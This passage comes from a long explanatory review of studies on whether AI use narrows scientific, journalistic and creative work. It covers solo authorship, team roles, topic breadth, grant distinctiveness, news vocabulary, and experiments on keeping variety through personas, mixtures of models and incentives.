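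Matsui suggests the change was largest where co-authors mostly did work that AI can do, such as writing, coding and statistics. Chemists and physicists still need colleagues to run experiments. In the arts and humanities, most scholars already wrote alone, so AI had few co-authors to replace.

The word "return" in the paper's title slightly overstates the change, because the share of solo papers began to rise in only 11 fields. The database also changed which journals it covered during these years. Among the journals it covered throughout, the share of solo papers kept falling, but much more slowly. Engineering had the biggest change, but its figure shrinks from about +2.5 to +0.65 when only those journals are counted, and individual engineers became no more likely to write alone.

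The overall figures could also have changed because different people started publishing. Matsui therefore followed individual authors and compared people with similar fields, career lengths, citations and output. Before 2022, the chance of an active author publishing a solo paper in a given year was falling by about 0.9 percentage points a year. That decline then also stopped or reversed. The change was at least as large among people who had published only with others for many years, so it isn't just habitual solo authors writing more.

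Another possible explanation is the pandemic, when scientists wrote many papers in large teams, but it doesn't fit the pattern across fields. If solo papers were recovering from the pandemic, they should have recovered most in the fields where they had dropped most. But solo papers in mathematics didn't drop during the pandemic and still did unusually well afterwards, while those in chemistry dropped and never recovered.

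This makes a simple recovery unlikely, but doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Matsui also found that the decline in solo papers seems to slow, though less decisively, when the dividing line is set before 2022. Most papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed.

Matsui estimated from the wording of papers how much of their text AI had modified. In every field on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, papers by several authors contained more AI-modified text than solo papers. So solo authors aren't simply the people who use AI most for writing. If AI is replacing co-authors, it must be doing so largely through work that doesn't affect the wording, such as coding and data analysis. That is plausible, and solo papers did shift slightly towards computational topics, but nobody observed these authors using AI.

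### Do solo authors cover less ground?

Matsui also measured the semantic distance between papers the same person published after 2022. The average distance was 0.089 between a person's solo papers and 0.115 between a person's co-authored papers, so the solo authors' range was about 23% narrower. Solo authors stayed as close to their own earlier co-authored work as people who kept co-authoring stayed to theirs.

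This doesn't fit the hope that AI will free people to explore new subjects. Matsui interprets this to mean that people now do alone part of what they used to do with colleagues.

The comparison covers only papers published after 2022, though, so the 23% figure doesn't show that AI narrowed anyone's work. Solo papers may have been just as narrow in 2015, since co-authors have always brought subjects of their own. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of working alone, we would need to know whether the gap has grown.

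Researchers' combined work may cover as wide a range as before, even if each person's range has narrowed. Suppose ten botanists used to write together about ten kinds of orchid, and each now writes alone about a different one. Each botanist covers less, but the group still covers all ten orchids. However, an expert on one orchid no longer has the chance to notice something odd about another while working on a shared paper. Matsui didn't measure how good or how original the solo papers were, so we can't tell from the study whether they suffered as a result.

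### Smaller teams or larger ones?

Teams may also be changing without shrinking to one person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, studied 144,930 multi-author articles published in PLOS and Nature journals between 2020 and 2025, and estimated how much of each text AI had modified. Among articles published after ChatGPT's release, they matched those containing a lot of AI-modified text to similar articles containing less, from the same journal and discipline.

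The articles with more AI-modified text had 6.13 authors on average, compared with 6.39 for the others. Their authors had been publishing for an average of 17.6 years, compared with 18.5. In the Nature journals alone, the difference in team size could have been due to chance.

Small teams may lead to AI use, rather than the reverse, because two young researchers with no senior colleague to edit their draft have more reason to ask AI for help. Zhang and colleagues point out that the estimates of AI use may also reflect professional editing or the habits of people writing in a second language.

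Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied who does what inside a team, using statements of each author's contribution to 117,211 papers published in the journal PLOS ONE from 2018 to 2025. They grouped the contributions into six kinds of task, including ideation, data and coding, and writing.

Between 2022 and 2025, the share of team members credited with ideation fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share credited with writing fell by 2.7 points. For teams of ten, that is about one fewer ideation credit for every four papers. Authors were taking on more kinds of task before 2022, but then began to take on slightly fewer, and their roles overlapped less.

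Nearly all of this change came from teams whose exact members hadn't published together before. Teams that had already worked together showed no clear change. This makes a change in how the journal collected the statements a less likely explanation, since it would presumably have affected both groups. It also suggests that people who are used to working together keep doing so, at least for a while.

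The changes are small, and the statements record only whether someone contributed, not how much. But they are more directly relevant to new ideas than the number of authors is. If a statistician used to help plan a study and now only checks the analysis, the author list stays the same, but the team loses one person's view of what to study.

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined research proposals to a large international funding agency, including those it rejected. Projects that used AI had larger teams, spent more of their money on people and took on a wider range of tasks. In these projects, AI seems to complement collaborators rather than replace them.

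The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as using AI. A proposal mentions AI when it is one of the project's methods, and a project that builds its own image-recognition system needs someone with that skill. A researcher who asks a chatbot to fix some code probably won't mention it. AI could therefore add a specialist to some projects while removing a helper from others.

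This can't explain everything, because a study of AI as a research method also found smaller teams. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues found that natural-science papers using AI had 1.33 fewer authors on average than other papers. Most of the difference was in junior authors, with about two authors who had not yet led a project on AI papers and nearly three on other papers. The two studies may still be compatible, since a project with twelve staff can publish several papers with four authors each, but neither tested this.

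Outside science, counts of paid work are the closest thing to a record of how often people stop hiring specialists. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of online freelance marketplaces. Demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for work on AI rose. In China, employers advertised for design skills less often and for creativity and problem-solving more often. But in Denmark the effects on employment were below 1%.

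Some people clearly use AI for work they would once have paid someone to do, but we don't know how much novelty has been lost as a result. A shop that stops hiring a freelancer to write product descriptions probably reduces novelty very little. A children's writer who stops looking for an illustrator might reduce it much more, but the figures would count each case as one lost commission.

### Has research covered fewer topics?

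Hao and colleagues also provide the best-known evidence that AI narrows science. They used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI.

The study by Hao and colleagues covers AI methods of every kind. The most common ones include older techniques for sorting data and recognising images, and only the last few years of the study period include generative AI. Hao and colleagues describe their analysis of those years as preliminary. Their method would also miss a biologist who used ChatGPT to plan an experiment but didn't mention it in the abstract.

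To measure how much ground a batch of papers covers, researchers placed each paper as a point according to its meaning, found the average position, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it. For example, if five papers lie along a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average position is 4 and the most distant paper is 6 away. Without the paper at 10, the average would be 2.5 and the most distant papers only 1.5 away. The measure therefore depends almost entirely on the most unusual work in each batch.

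By this measure, AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than other papers. They also clustered more heavily around certain problems. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers followed the same popular work without building on each other's. Meanwhile, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

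AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, but this doesn't measure how much narrower science is now than it was before AI. If all the other research would have happened anyway, the AI papers added to the range of topics, however narrow they were. AI would have narrowed science only if people gave up more varied work to write these papers, and the large rewards for using AI are a reason to think that some did.

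A program that compares the meaning of papers may also place AI papers closer together just because they mention the same methods, as when one paper uses neural networks to find tumours and another uses them to find earthquakes. A useful check would be to compare papers that share some other method, such as a particular type of microscope.

The main factor Hao and colleagues could identify behind the clustering was the availability of data, because researchers use AI more in areas where data is plentiful. If so, an AI system that supplies missing data should have the opposite effect. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, is a good example. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories used to need a great deal of work to determine. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown rose by 15%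 to 40% compared with research on proteins whose shapes were already known.

AlphaFold didn't replace specialists either. Laboratories kept determining protein shapes at almost the same rate, and researchers seem to use the predictions alongside experiments. But companies don't yet seem to be developing more drugs for less-studied proteins.

AlphaFold supplies facts, much as Kinect supplied measurements, and leaves scientists to decide what to study. A chatbot can also suggest what to study. Grant proposals are better evidence of that influence, because a proposal is mostly a description of an idea.

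Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones, and all the public summaries of projects funded from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how much of each summary AI had modified, then ranked the summaries by distinctiveness, measured as semantic distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before.

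Project summaries with more AI-modified text were closer to recently funded work. When projects were ranked by their distance from that work, going from low to high AI involvement lowered a project's rank by about 5 places out of 100 among NSF awards and about 4 among NIH awards. The comparison is between projects by the same researcher, so the drop isn't explained by researchers who propose more conventional work using AI more.

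To test whether AI had only made the summaries sound alike, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021, before many people used AI. The rewritten versions were about as distinctive as the originals, so the measure seems to respond more to ideas than to wording. The main doubt about many of the similarity scores in experiments is that they may reflect wording more than ideas.

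A researcher might still use AI more for a safe proposal written in a hurry, and spend more of her own time on a strange one she cares about. In that case the safe idea would have led to the AI use. Qian and colleagues call their results correlations for this kind of reason.

The drop in distinctiveness would matter more if funding agencies rewarded it. At the NIH, a researcher's proposals were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded when they had a high level of AI involvement. At the NSF there was no clear difference. If AI caused the increase at the NIH, researchers face a dilemma similar to that of the ten writers selling sea stories, because each has a good reason to use AI even if she would prefer a more varied field.

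### What happens to the average when people publish more?

The rapid growth in the number of papers makes all these averages harder to interpret. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), called this a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

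As with the hundred authors who became a thousand, thin papers like these can lower the average novelty even if scientists write as many novel papers as before.

Extra papers could also explain part of the rise in solo authorship. A scientist who writes four papers a year with colleagues, and now uses AI to write a short fifth one alone, adds a solo paper without giving up any collaboration. The change Matsui found was largest among people with five or fewer papers in their whole careers and among papers that hadn't been through peer review. AI could produce this pattern without reducing collaboration, either by making it easier to finish a small paper alone or, as Matsui acknowledges, by helping people mass-produce weak papers.

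When the number of works grows, the best one can improve while the average gets worse, because there are more chances for something exceptional. The table shows this with invented numbers for works whose novelty scores follow a bell curve. The last column gives the most novel work's expected score.

| | Number of works | Average score | Standard deviation | Score of the most novel work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
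| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 10 | 75 |
| With AI: more works, lower average | 1,000 | 47 | 10 | 79 |
| With AI: more works, lower average, scores closer together | 1,000 | 47 | 8 | 73 |

In the second row, the typical work is less novel than before, but the most novel work is more novel. In the third row, AI has also made very unusual works rarer, and even ten times as many attempts don't make up for it. To tell whether culture has lost its most original work, we need to know how many works people made and how much they varied, as well as their average novelty.

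Readers also have to find the best work. If they only have time for 100 of the 1,000 works in the second row, the most novel one they see will score about 72, which is lower than before. Publishing more could therefore make published work feel less original even when more original work exists. The higher volume is one reason arXiv's moderators have a harder job than they did two years ago.

### Did the best work change?

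Several studies look separately at the most successful work. The results depend, again, on what people used AI for.

Where AI helped with writing, people seem to have produced more papers, but not more highly cited ones. Qian and colleagues found that NIH projects whose summaries had more AI involvement led to about 5% more papers, with no clear increase in papers among the most cited 5% or 1%. However, the study covers only the first year or two after each award, and unusual work often takes longer to attract attention. Zhang and colleagues found that articles with more AI-modified text received more citations in their first year, but early citations are a weak measure of novelty, since clear writing also helps people find and cite a paper.

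Where researchers used AI as a method, there are signs that the best work improved. Hosseinioun and colleagues found only modest short-run gains from AI, concentrated among the most successful projects. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) rated the creativity of more than a million papers by combining measures of novelty with citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, a large advantage given that the average paper's chance is about 10%.

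Ding and colleagues measured novelty by whether a paper combined existing knowledge in an unusual way and whether it introduced new phrases, which they treated as a sign of new concepts. Researchers who applied existing AI tools to their subject did best on unusual combinations, while those who modified AI for a particular problem did relatively better on new concepts. This resembles the difference between Boden's combinational creativity and something closer to transformational creativity, although a new phrase can be merely a new name for an old idea.

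These results are evidence against the claim that work done with AI is always less novel. But they cover AI use since 2004, and most of the users could build or apply a technical method. Ambitious scientists may also have been quicker to try AI, and would have written unusual papers without it. The study is weak evidence about researchers with little training who ask a chatbot for a topic.

Hao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with these. They found that AI papers were less spread out, using a measure that depends on the most unusual papers. But a paper can be novel without lying far from the centre of its field. A chemist who uses AI to find a surprising reaction in a heavily studied family of compounds has made an unusual combination within a familiar area. If thousands of chemists do the same, science can gain many creative papers and still cover a narrower range of topics.

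The evidence on visual art also suggests a gap between typical users of AI and the best ones. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Long et al., 2026) describes a study by Zhou and colleagues of people on a large art-sharing website. A small group of the artists who adopted AI made more novel work than similar artists who didn't. The work of those who used it passively became no more novel.

So an average over everyone who adopted AI would hide the small group's gains, while a list of the most striking pictures would leave out most adopters. Zhou and colleagues compared artists who used AI with similar artists who didn't, but the successful group may still have been more adventurous to begin with. Their finding also doesn't cover how diverse the website's pictures are as a whole.

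### Are newspapers using the same words?

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 sentences in each language from news published in 2020 and 2021. Juzek gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the first half of each sentence to complete, then compared the model's endings with what the journalists had written. In English, the word "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

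Juzek listed the 20 words that the model overused most in each of 34 languages and counted them in real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average across all 34 languages, they became 15.1% more common, while a set of words that people and the model used about equally became 4.5% less common. The increase was 89% in Romanian news and 71% in German.

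The lists were also similar across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" ranked among the 200 most overused words in 24 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" did so in 18. If journalists adopt the words that the same model overuses, news may become more alike even across languages that have little in common.

Juzek didn't know which articles AI had helped to write, so some of the increase may come from journalists who picked up these words by reading AI text. The news itself may also have made some words more common. Reporters wrote a great deal about new technology in 2023 and 2024, and would probably have used "innovative" more often anyway.

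Counting words doesn't measure novelty. A story that uncovers a bribery scandal is just as new whether it says the minister "emphasised" or "insisted on" his innocence. The counts also cover all the news together, so they can't show whether the most original reporting changed. Juzek cites an earlier study of English-language news, which found that words language models favour had become more common but found no clear evidence that the articles had become more alike.

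## Does the loss of variety come from AI itself or from how it is used?

In the story experiment by Doshi and Hauser, every writer's ideas came from one model and one prompt. If arrangements like this cause the loss of variety, changing them should reduce the loss. Researchers have tried using several models, telling a model to write as different people, dividing the work differently and paying people to be original.

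### How does variety change as more people use AI?

Most experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with one in which nobody does, but real populations include people with and without it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for mixed populations.

Suppose each person in a large population makes one work. To measure variety, we pick two works at random, score how different they are from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and average the scores over many picks. If a share x of people use AI, a pick can turn out in these ways:

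- Neither author used AI. The chance of this is (1 − x)², and the average difference between two such works is H.
- Both authors used AI. The chance is x², and the average difference is A.
- Only one of them did. The chance is 2x(1 − x), and the average difference is B.

The variety of the whole population's work is therefore:

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

When half the population uses AI, H and A each count for a quarter of the total and B counts for half. The table shows the formula's results for two invented populations.

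| Share of people using AI | AI-assisted works are alike and close to unaided ones (H = 0.60, A = 0.40, B = 0.55) | AI-assisted works are varied and far from unaided ones (H = 0.60, A = 0.55, B = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 25% | 0.569 | 0.634 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.638 |
| 75% | 0.469 | 0.609 |
| 100% | 0.400 | 0.550 |

In the population with B = 0.70, AI leads people to make works that hardly anyone would have made without it, so the first users add variety. Variety peaks when 40% of people use AI and falls below its starting level when more than 80% do. In general, the first users raise variety if B is larger than H. Once everyone uses AI, variety depends only on A, because no unaided works remain.

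The loss of variety also speeds up as more people adopt AI. In the population with B = 0.55, the first quarter of people to adopt it reduced variety by 0.031 and the last quarter by 0.069. In Nguyen and colleagues' measure, B can't be smaller than the average of H and A, so each new group of users always reduces variety more, or adds less, than the group before. A survey taken while few people used AI could therefore find almost no harm, or even a benefit, and poorly predict what happens later.

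An average difference can also be misleading. Suppose half the authors let AI write almost the same story, one that no unaided author would have written. If the average difference is 0.60 between two unaided stories (H), 0.10 between two AI stories (A) and 0.90 between one of each (B), variety comes to 0.625. That is higher than if everyone had written alone, although half the stories are nearly identical. A rise in this measure when only some authors use AI is therefore good news only if A is also reasonably high.

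### One model or several?

In a study of 2,250 people, Nguyen and colleagues collected 4,400 short pieces of writing to measure these quantities in practice. Some participants proposed a creative explanation for a strange event, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one. Others wrote a story of three to five sentences using three given words.

People either worked alone or shared the work with AI. The AI could suggest ideas for the person to write up, write up the person's ideas, revise the person's draft, or produce a draft for the person to edit. For comparison, the researchers also collected answers written entirely by AI, to represent people who simply copy its output.

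The AI was either a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3, or a mixture of five models from different companies. In the mixture, the model was also told to take the point of view of an imaginary person, or persona, such as a fan of crime novels who lives in Washington, D.C.

With a single model, raters scored the work higher as more people used AI, but variety generally fell, most steeply when people copied. When asked about the stars, people suggested an artist rubbing out an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. The model suggested a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

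The mixture prevented much of this loss. If everyone copied the AI's answer, using the mixture instead of the single model raised variety by 44% of the unaided level for explanations and 46% for stories. More than half of the gain came from giving Qwen3 personas, and the rest from adding the other models. When AI only suggested ideas and people did the writing, the mixture made little difference because little variety had been lost.

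Similarity scores can respond to wording as well as ideas, so Nguyen and colleagues checked theirs in a separate study. Three people sorted batches of 20 explanations, grouping those that made the same point. This time the single model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the mixture contained ten other models.

| Who wrote the 20 explanations | Average number of different explanations |
|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 |
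| One model | 1.8 |
| Ten models with personas | 7.2 |
| People, with ideas from one model | 7.7 |
| People, with ideas from ten models with personas | 8.5 |

The study used only two questions, so the small differences near the top of the range could be due to chance. The gap between one model and everything else is much too large to be due to chance, and it is also hard to attribute to style because the judges were counting ideas.

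Mixing models for variety seems to conflict with evidence that different companies' models give similar answers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this. It compared sets of new product ideas for college students, scoring each set's variety from 0 to 1. Students' own ideas scored 0.773, and a pool drawn equally from four companies' models scored 0.763, not a significant difference.

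But the best single model in the pool scored 0.756 by itself, so pooling improved on it very little. The advantage was much larger over OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.495, partly because it kept suggesting desk organisers. Pooling may therefore mainly help people avoid relying on an unusually repetitive model, with less benefit for those who already use one of the more varied models.

### Who should have the idea, and who should write it?

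If Mollick and Altman are right that people have distinct ideas before the work begins, those who bring their own ideas and let AI do the writing should produce work about as varied as they would without it. If Chiang is right that much of an idea forms during writing, their work should be more alike. The study by Nguyen and colleagues tests this fairly directly.

With a single model, works were less varied when AI wrote up people's ideas than when people wrote up AI's ideas. People who wrote from AI's ideas produced more varied explanations than people working alone, and only slightly less varied stories. This favours Chiang's view, because variety depended more on who did the writing than on who had the idea. However, the AI's ideas were only three to five words long and people could ask for new ones, so they had far more left to decide than someone who receives a complete plot.

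*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* gives a more balanced result. In this experiment, someone planned a story, someone else wrote it, and then others reviewed and revised it twice. People did all the steps for some stories, and GPT-4 Turbo did them all for others. For the rest, people did one kind of step and the model did everything else.

Stories from all-human chains scored 0.53 for variety and those from all-AI chains 0.19. When a person only reviewed the drafts, the score was 0.21, so commenting on AI's work hardly helped. The score was 0.28 when a person wrote the first draft, 0.36 when a person planned the story and 0.40 when a person revised it.

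A human plan therefore preserved roughly half of the extra variety that all-human stories had over all-AI ones. Some of what makes people's stories different is already in the plan, and some is lost when AI does the writing, so neither side of the disagreement is entirely right, at least for stories of a few hundred words.

Two rounds of AI review and revision also reduced variety less when a person had planned the story (by 0.04) than when a person had written the draft (by 0.08). AI revisions mostly reworded the story or added detail, while people were more likely to remove parts of the plot or change their meaning. A plan sets out what the story is about, and rewording mostly doesn't change that.

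Some of the human variety was of doubtful value. Raters generally found the all-human stories less creative than the all-AI ones, at 4.35 compared with 5.10 out of 7, while stories with human planning did not differ significantly from the all-AI ones. In one story, though, departing from the plan helped. One person ignored the plan and wrote about a young man asleep on a bench, the next person turned him into an AI waking up for the first time, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

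For product ideas, having people choose the problem may be enough to preserve variety. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o a student's idea and asked for a different product that solved the same problem. The resulting set scored 0.739 for variety, compared with 0.679 when the model chose its own problems. One student proposed a high-heeled shoe that converts for walking, having noticed that people want to dress up but also have to get home. That observation still shapes any alternative the model suggests.

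Steering the model without adding anything new seems to help less. Terwiesch and colleagues re-analysed a 2024 experiment by Boussioux and colleagues about businesses that reuse materials. In some conditions, a person asked GPT-4 for a solution and then for a different one. The average similarity between these solutions was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for solutions the model produced in separate sessions and 0.38 for solutions people came up with by themselves. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so they don't prove that bringing the model a problem works better than asking it for something different, but the contrast is large.

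### Can one model stand in for many people?

If a model suggests similar ideas because it always writes in the same persona, giving it different personas might make its ideas more varied. Wan and Kalman (2025) tested this in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* by repeating the Doshi and Hauser experiment with one change. They created ten personas and had a model write 30 plots as each one, all about an adventure on another planet. One persona, Carlos from the Caribbean, loves comedy, and his plots included learning to talk to aliens through balloon animals.

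Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for plots that GPT-4 wrote from the original request. People then wrote stories with no plot, with the option of one plot, or with up to five, all picked at random from the 300. Stories were 0.49 points less similar when writers could get one plot than when they had none, and 0.36 points less similar when they could get up to five, but both differences could easily have been chance. In the original experiment, similarity rose by 0.87 and 0.72 points.

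Wan and Kalman analysed only 97 stories, and call their study underpowered because it had just a 55% chance of detecting differences as small as those it found. This is a good reason to doubt that personas made the stories more varied than unaided ones, but a weaker reason to doubt that they prevented the loss of variety, because the plausible range for writers with one plot runs from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 0.5, which excludes the original rise of 0.87.

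The researchers did not test whether the stories were still better than those written without AI. If personas had also removed that benefit, they would have prevented the loss of variety only by making the AI's help useless.

Other results are mixed:

- Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. The variety of its product ideas rose from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the students' 0.773.
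- In their re-analysis of the experiment by Boussioux and colleagues, random personas made solutions more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.62 when a person asked for one solution at a time.
- Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, gave three models different personalities for writing stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects. Variety rose in eight of nine tests, but usually stayed below that of people.
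- *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary personas restored "partitioning", which is the tendency of different people to draw on different knowledge, at the cost of fixation. In other words, the simulated people differed more from one another, but each stayed closer to their own earlier ideas.

A persona probably helps when it gives the model specific material to work with, such as a night-shift nurse's trouble sleeping in daylight, which a product could solve. Terwiesch and colleagues found that random constraints, such as requiring the product to fold flat into an envelope, also raised variety a good deal, while adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the request had little effect. Stranger personas didn't reliably do better. Ideas from characters such as Martians were less like the students' ideas but still similar to one another.

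Fixation within each persona matters less if every user gets a different one. One person who asks for ten ideas will still get rather similar ones, but the ideas that ten people receive will be more varied. Fixation is a more serious problem for a company that wants one person to produce a wide range of ideas.

Personas also don't necessarily make ideas new. A model that writes as a joke-loving man from the Caribbean may be repeating what people have often written about such men. Ten different stereotypes raise collective diversity even if each one is familiar. The experiments measured how much the works differed from each other. A careful test would also compare them with earlier published stories.

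Some of the missing variety may not be worth recovering. In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, potential buyers were on average less interested in students' ideas that were very different from anything the AI had suggested.

### Can rewards or warnings help?

In most experiments, people have little reason to be original, because they are paid for finishing and the quickest way to finish is to accept the AI's first suggestion. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether people behave differently when they are paid for originality. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half had a chatbot, which they could use as they liked. Jo and Raghavan offered some participants bonuses for being among the most original and others for meeting a standard of technical quality.

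In the camera trial, people with AI wrote more varied pitches when they were rewarded for originality, according to six of seven measures of similarity in meaning or style. Stories mostly showed the same pattern, but this could have been chance. In both trials, work done with AI was still less varied than work done without it on most of these measures, even when originality was rewarded.

The extra variety seems to have come from people's own writing. Most participants with AI asked it for a complete draft, and the first drafts were very alike, with many stories opening with "I woke up in". In the camera trial, 87% of the three-word phrases in a typical person's pitch came from the AI when people were paid for quality, compared with 67% when they were paid for originality. In the story trial, people paid for originality spent up to 50% longer writing requests to the AI, without a matching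 gain in variety.

Pitches by people paid for originality scored slightly lower for technical quality. But among pitches with the same quality score, theirs were still more varied, so the variety wasn't just a result of worse writing.

Rewards don't always work this well. Many of the websites in *One Tool, One Taste?* looked alike even though the students got marks for original design. Skill may be one reason. Anyone who can write can replace a sentence the AI suggests, but someone who can only build a website by describing it to AI has no other way to change the design. If so, losing specialised skill would make it harder for people to avoid the AI's usual output, even when they want to.

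People also can't avoid a common idea if they don't know it's common. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a tool that shows them which ideas are common. The tool asks a model the same question 12 times and maps the answers, marking the zone where most of them fall. The user can move a slider to get answers further from that zone.

Of 16 people who regularly used AI for creative work, 11 said they would use the tool's strongest setting for several kinds of task, while three said the same of ordinary AI answers. They also rated the tool's answers as more useful and coherent. This suggests people don't necessarily prefer the most typical answer, although what 16 people say they would use is weak evidence of what they would do at work.

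The map shows the model's usual outputs, not what other people have made. If thousands of users avoid the same usual outputs, they could all end up with similar alternatives. Something like this happened when Terwiesch and colleagues repeatedly told a model to make its product ideas bolder. The ideas became more alike because the model added a scent to many of the products.

### Would people choose the more varied methods?

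Nearly all these experiments assign people to a way of working, but Nguyen and colleagues also ran a small study in which people could accept or refuse help. About 50 people in each group saw one kind of help from GPT-5.4 before writing their explanations. The table gives results for each whole group, including those who refused, scaled so that the result for people without AI is 1.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Variety | Quality | Time spent |
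|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas only | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Variety in each group was close to what the researchers calculated by mixing works from people with and without AI, so the formula seems to hold when people choose for themselves.

People were at least as willing to accept ideas as finished answers, which is encouraging because taking only ideas is better for variety. But each person saw only one kind of help, so the study can't show which kind they would choose from a chatbot that offers them all. Finished answers gave the largest gain in quality and saved the most time. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, where people could ask for anything, 91% of those with AI in the story trial and 83% in the camera trial asked for at least one complete draft. People with more experience of AI also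 tended to keep more of its text.

People may also face the same incentive as the ten writers selling sea stories, who each gained by using AI. Azad and Baten describe when it would still be worth avoiding AI. They start with a number, D, for how much more alike a model's answers are than people's. If X other people use the same model, they take the chance of avoiding any extra overlap to be e^(−XD), where e is about 2.718. If standing out is worth V to a writer, using the model costs her:

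V × (1 − e^(−XD))

She should use it only if the improvement in her work is worth more than this.

For slogans that GPT-5.4 writes from an ordinary request, D is 0.33. If standing out is worth £100, using the same model as ten other people costs a writer £96. Personas lower D to 0.03 and the cost to £26. But with a hundred other users, the cost rises to about £95 even with personas. Personas therefore delay the problem as more people use the model, but don't remove it.

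The formula probably overestimates these costs because it treats D, a difference between average similarity scores, as the chance that two slogans clash. Two slogans can be somewhat alike without any customer confusing them. Still, the formula shows why a method that works for a few dozen people in an experiment may not work for millions. It also assumes that the writer knows how many rivals use the same model and how alike its answers are, but few people know this.

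Building variety into the AI might therefore work better than asking users for it. Wan and Kalman's writers only had to press a button, as in the original experiment, to get a more unusual plot. Wan and Kalman conclude that the loss of variety may come from uniform ways of using AI, not from a limit of the technology. The evidence supports this for small groups, since the same model produced varied or repetitive suggestions depending on how the researchers set it up.

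A company that runs a chatbot has less reason than a researcher to vary the chatbot's answers. Its customers see only their own answers, so they can tell whether a plot is good but not whether a thousand other people have received it. The company would also need far more variety than the experiments did. Three hundred plots are plenty for the 65 people in Wan and Kalman's study who could ask for one, but if a million people drew from the same 300, each plot would go to more than 3,000 of them on average.
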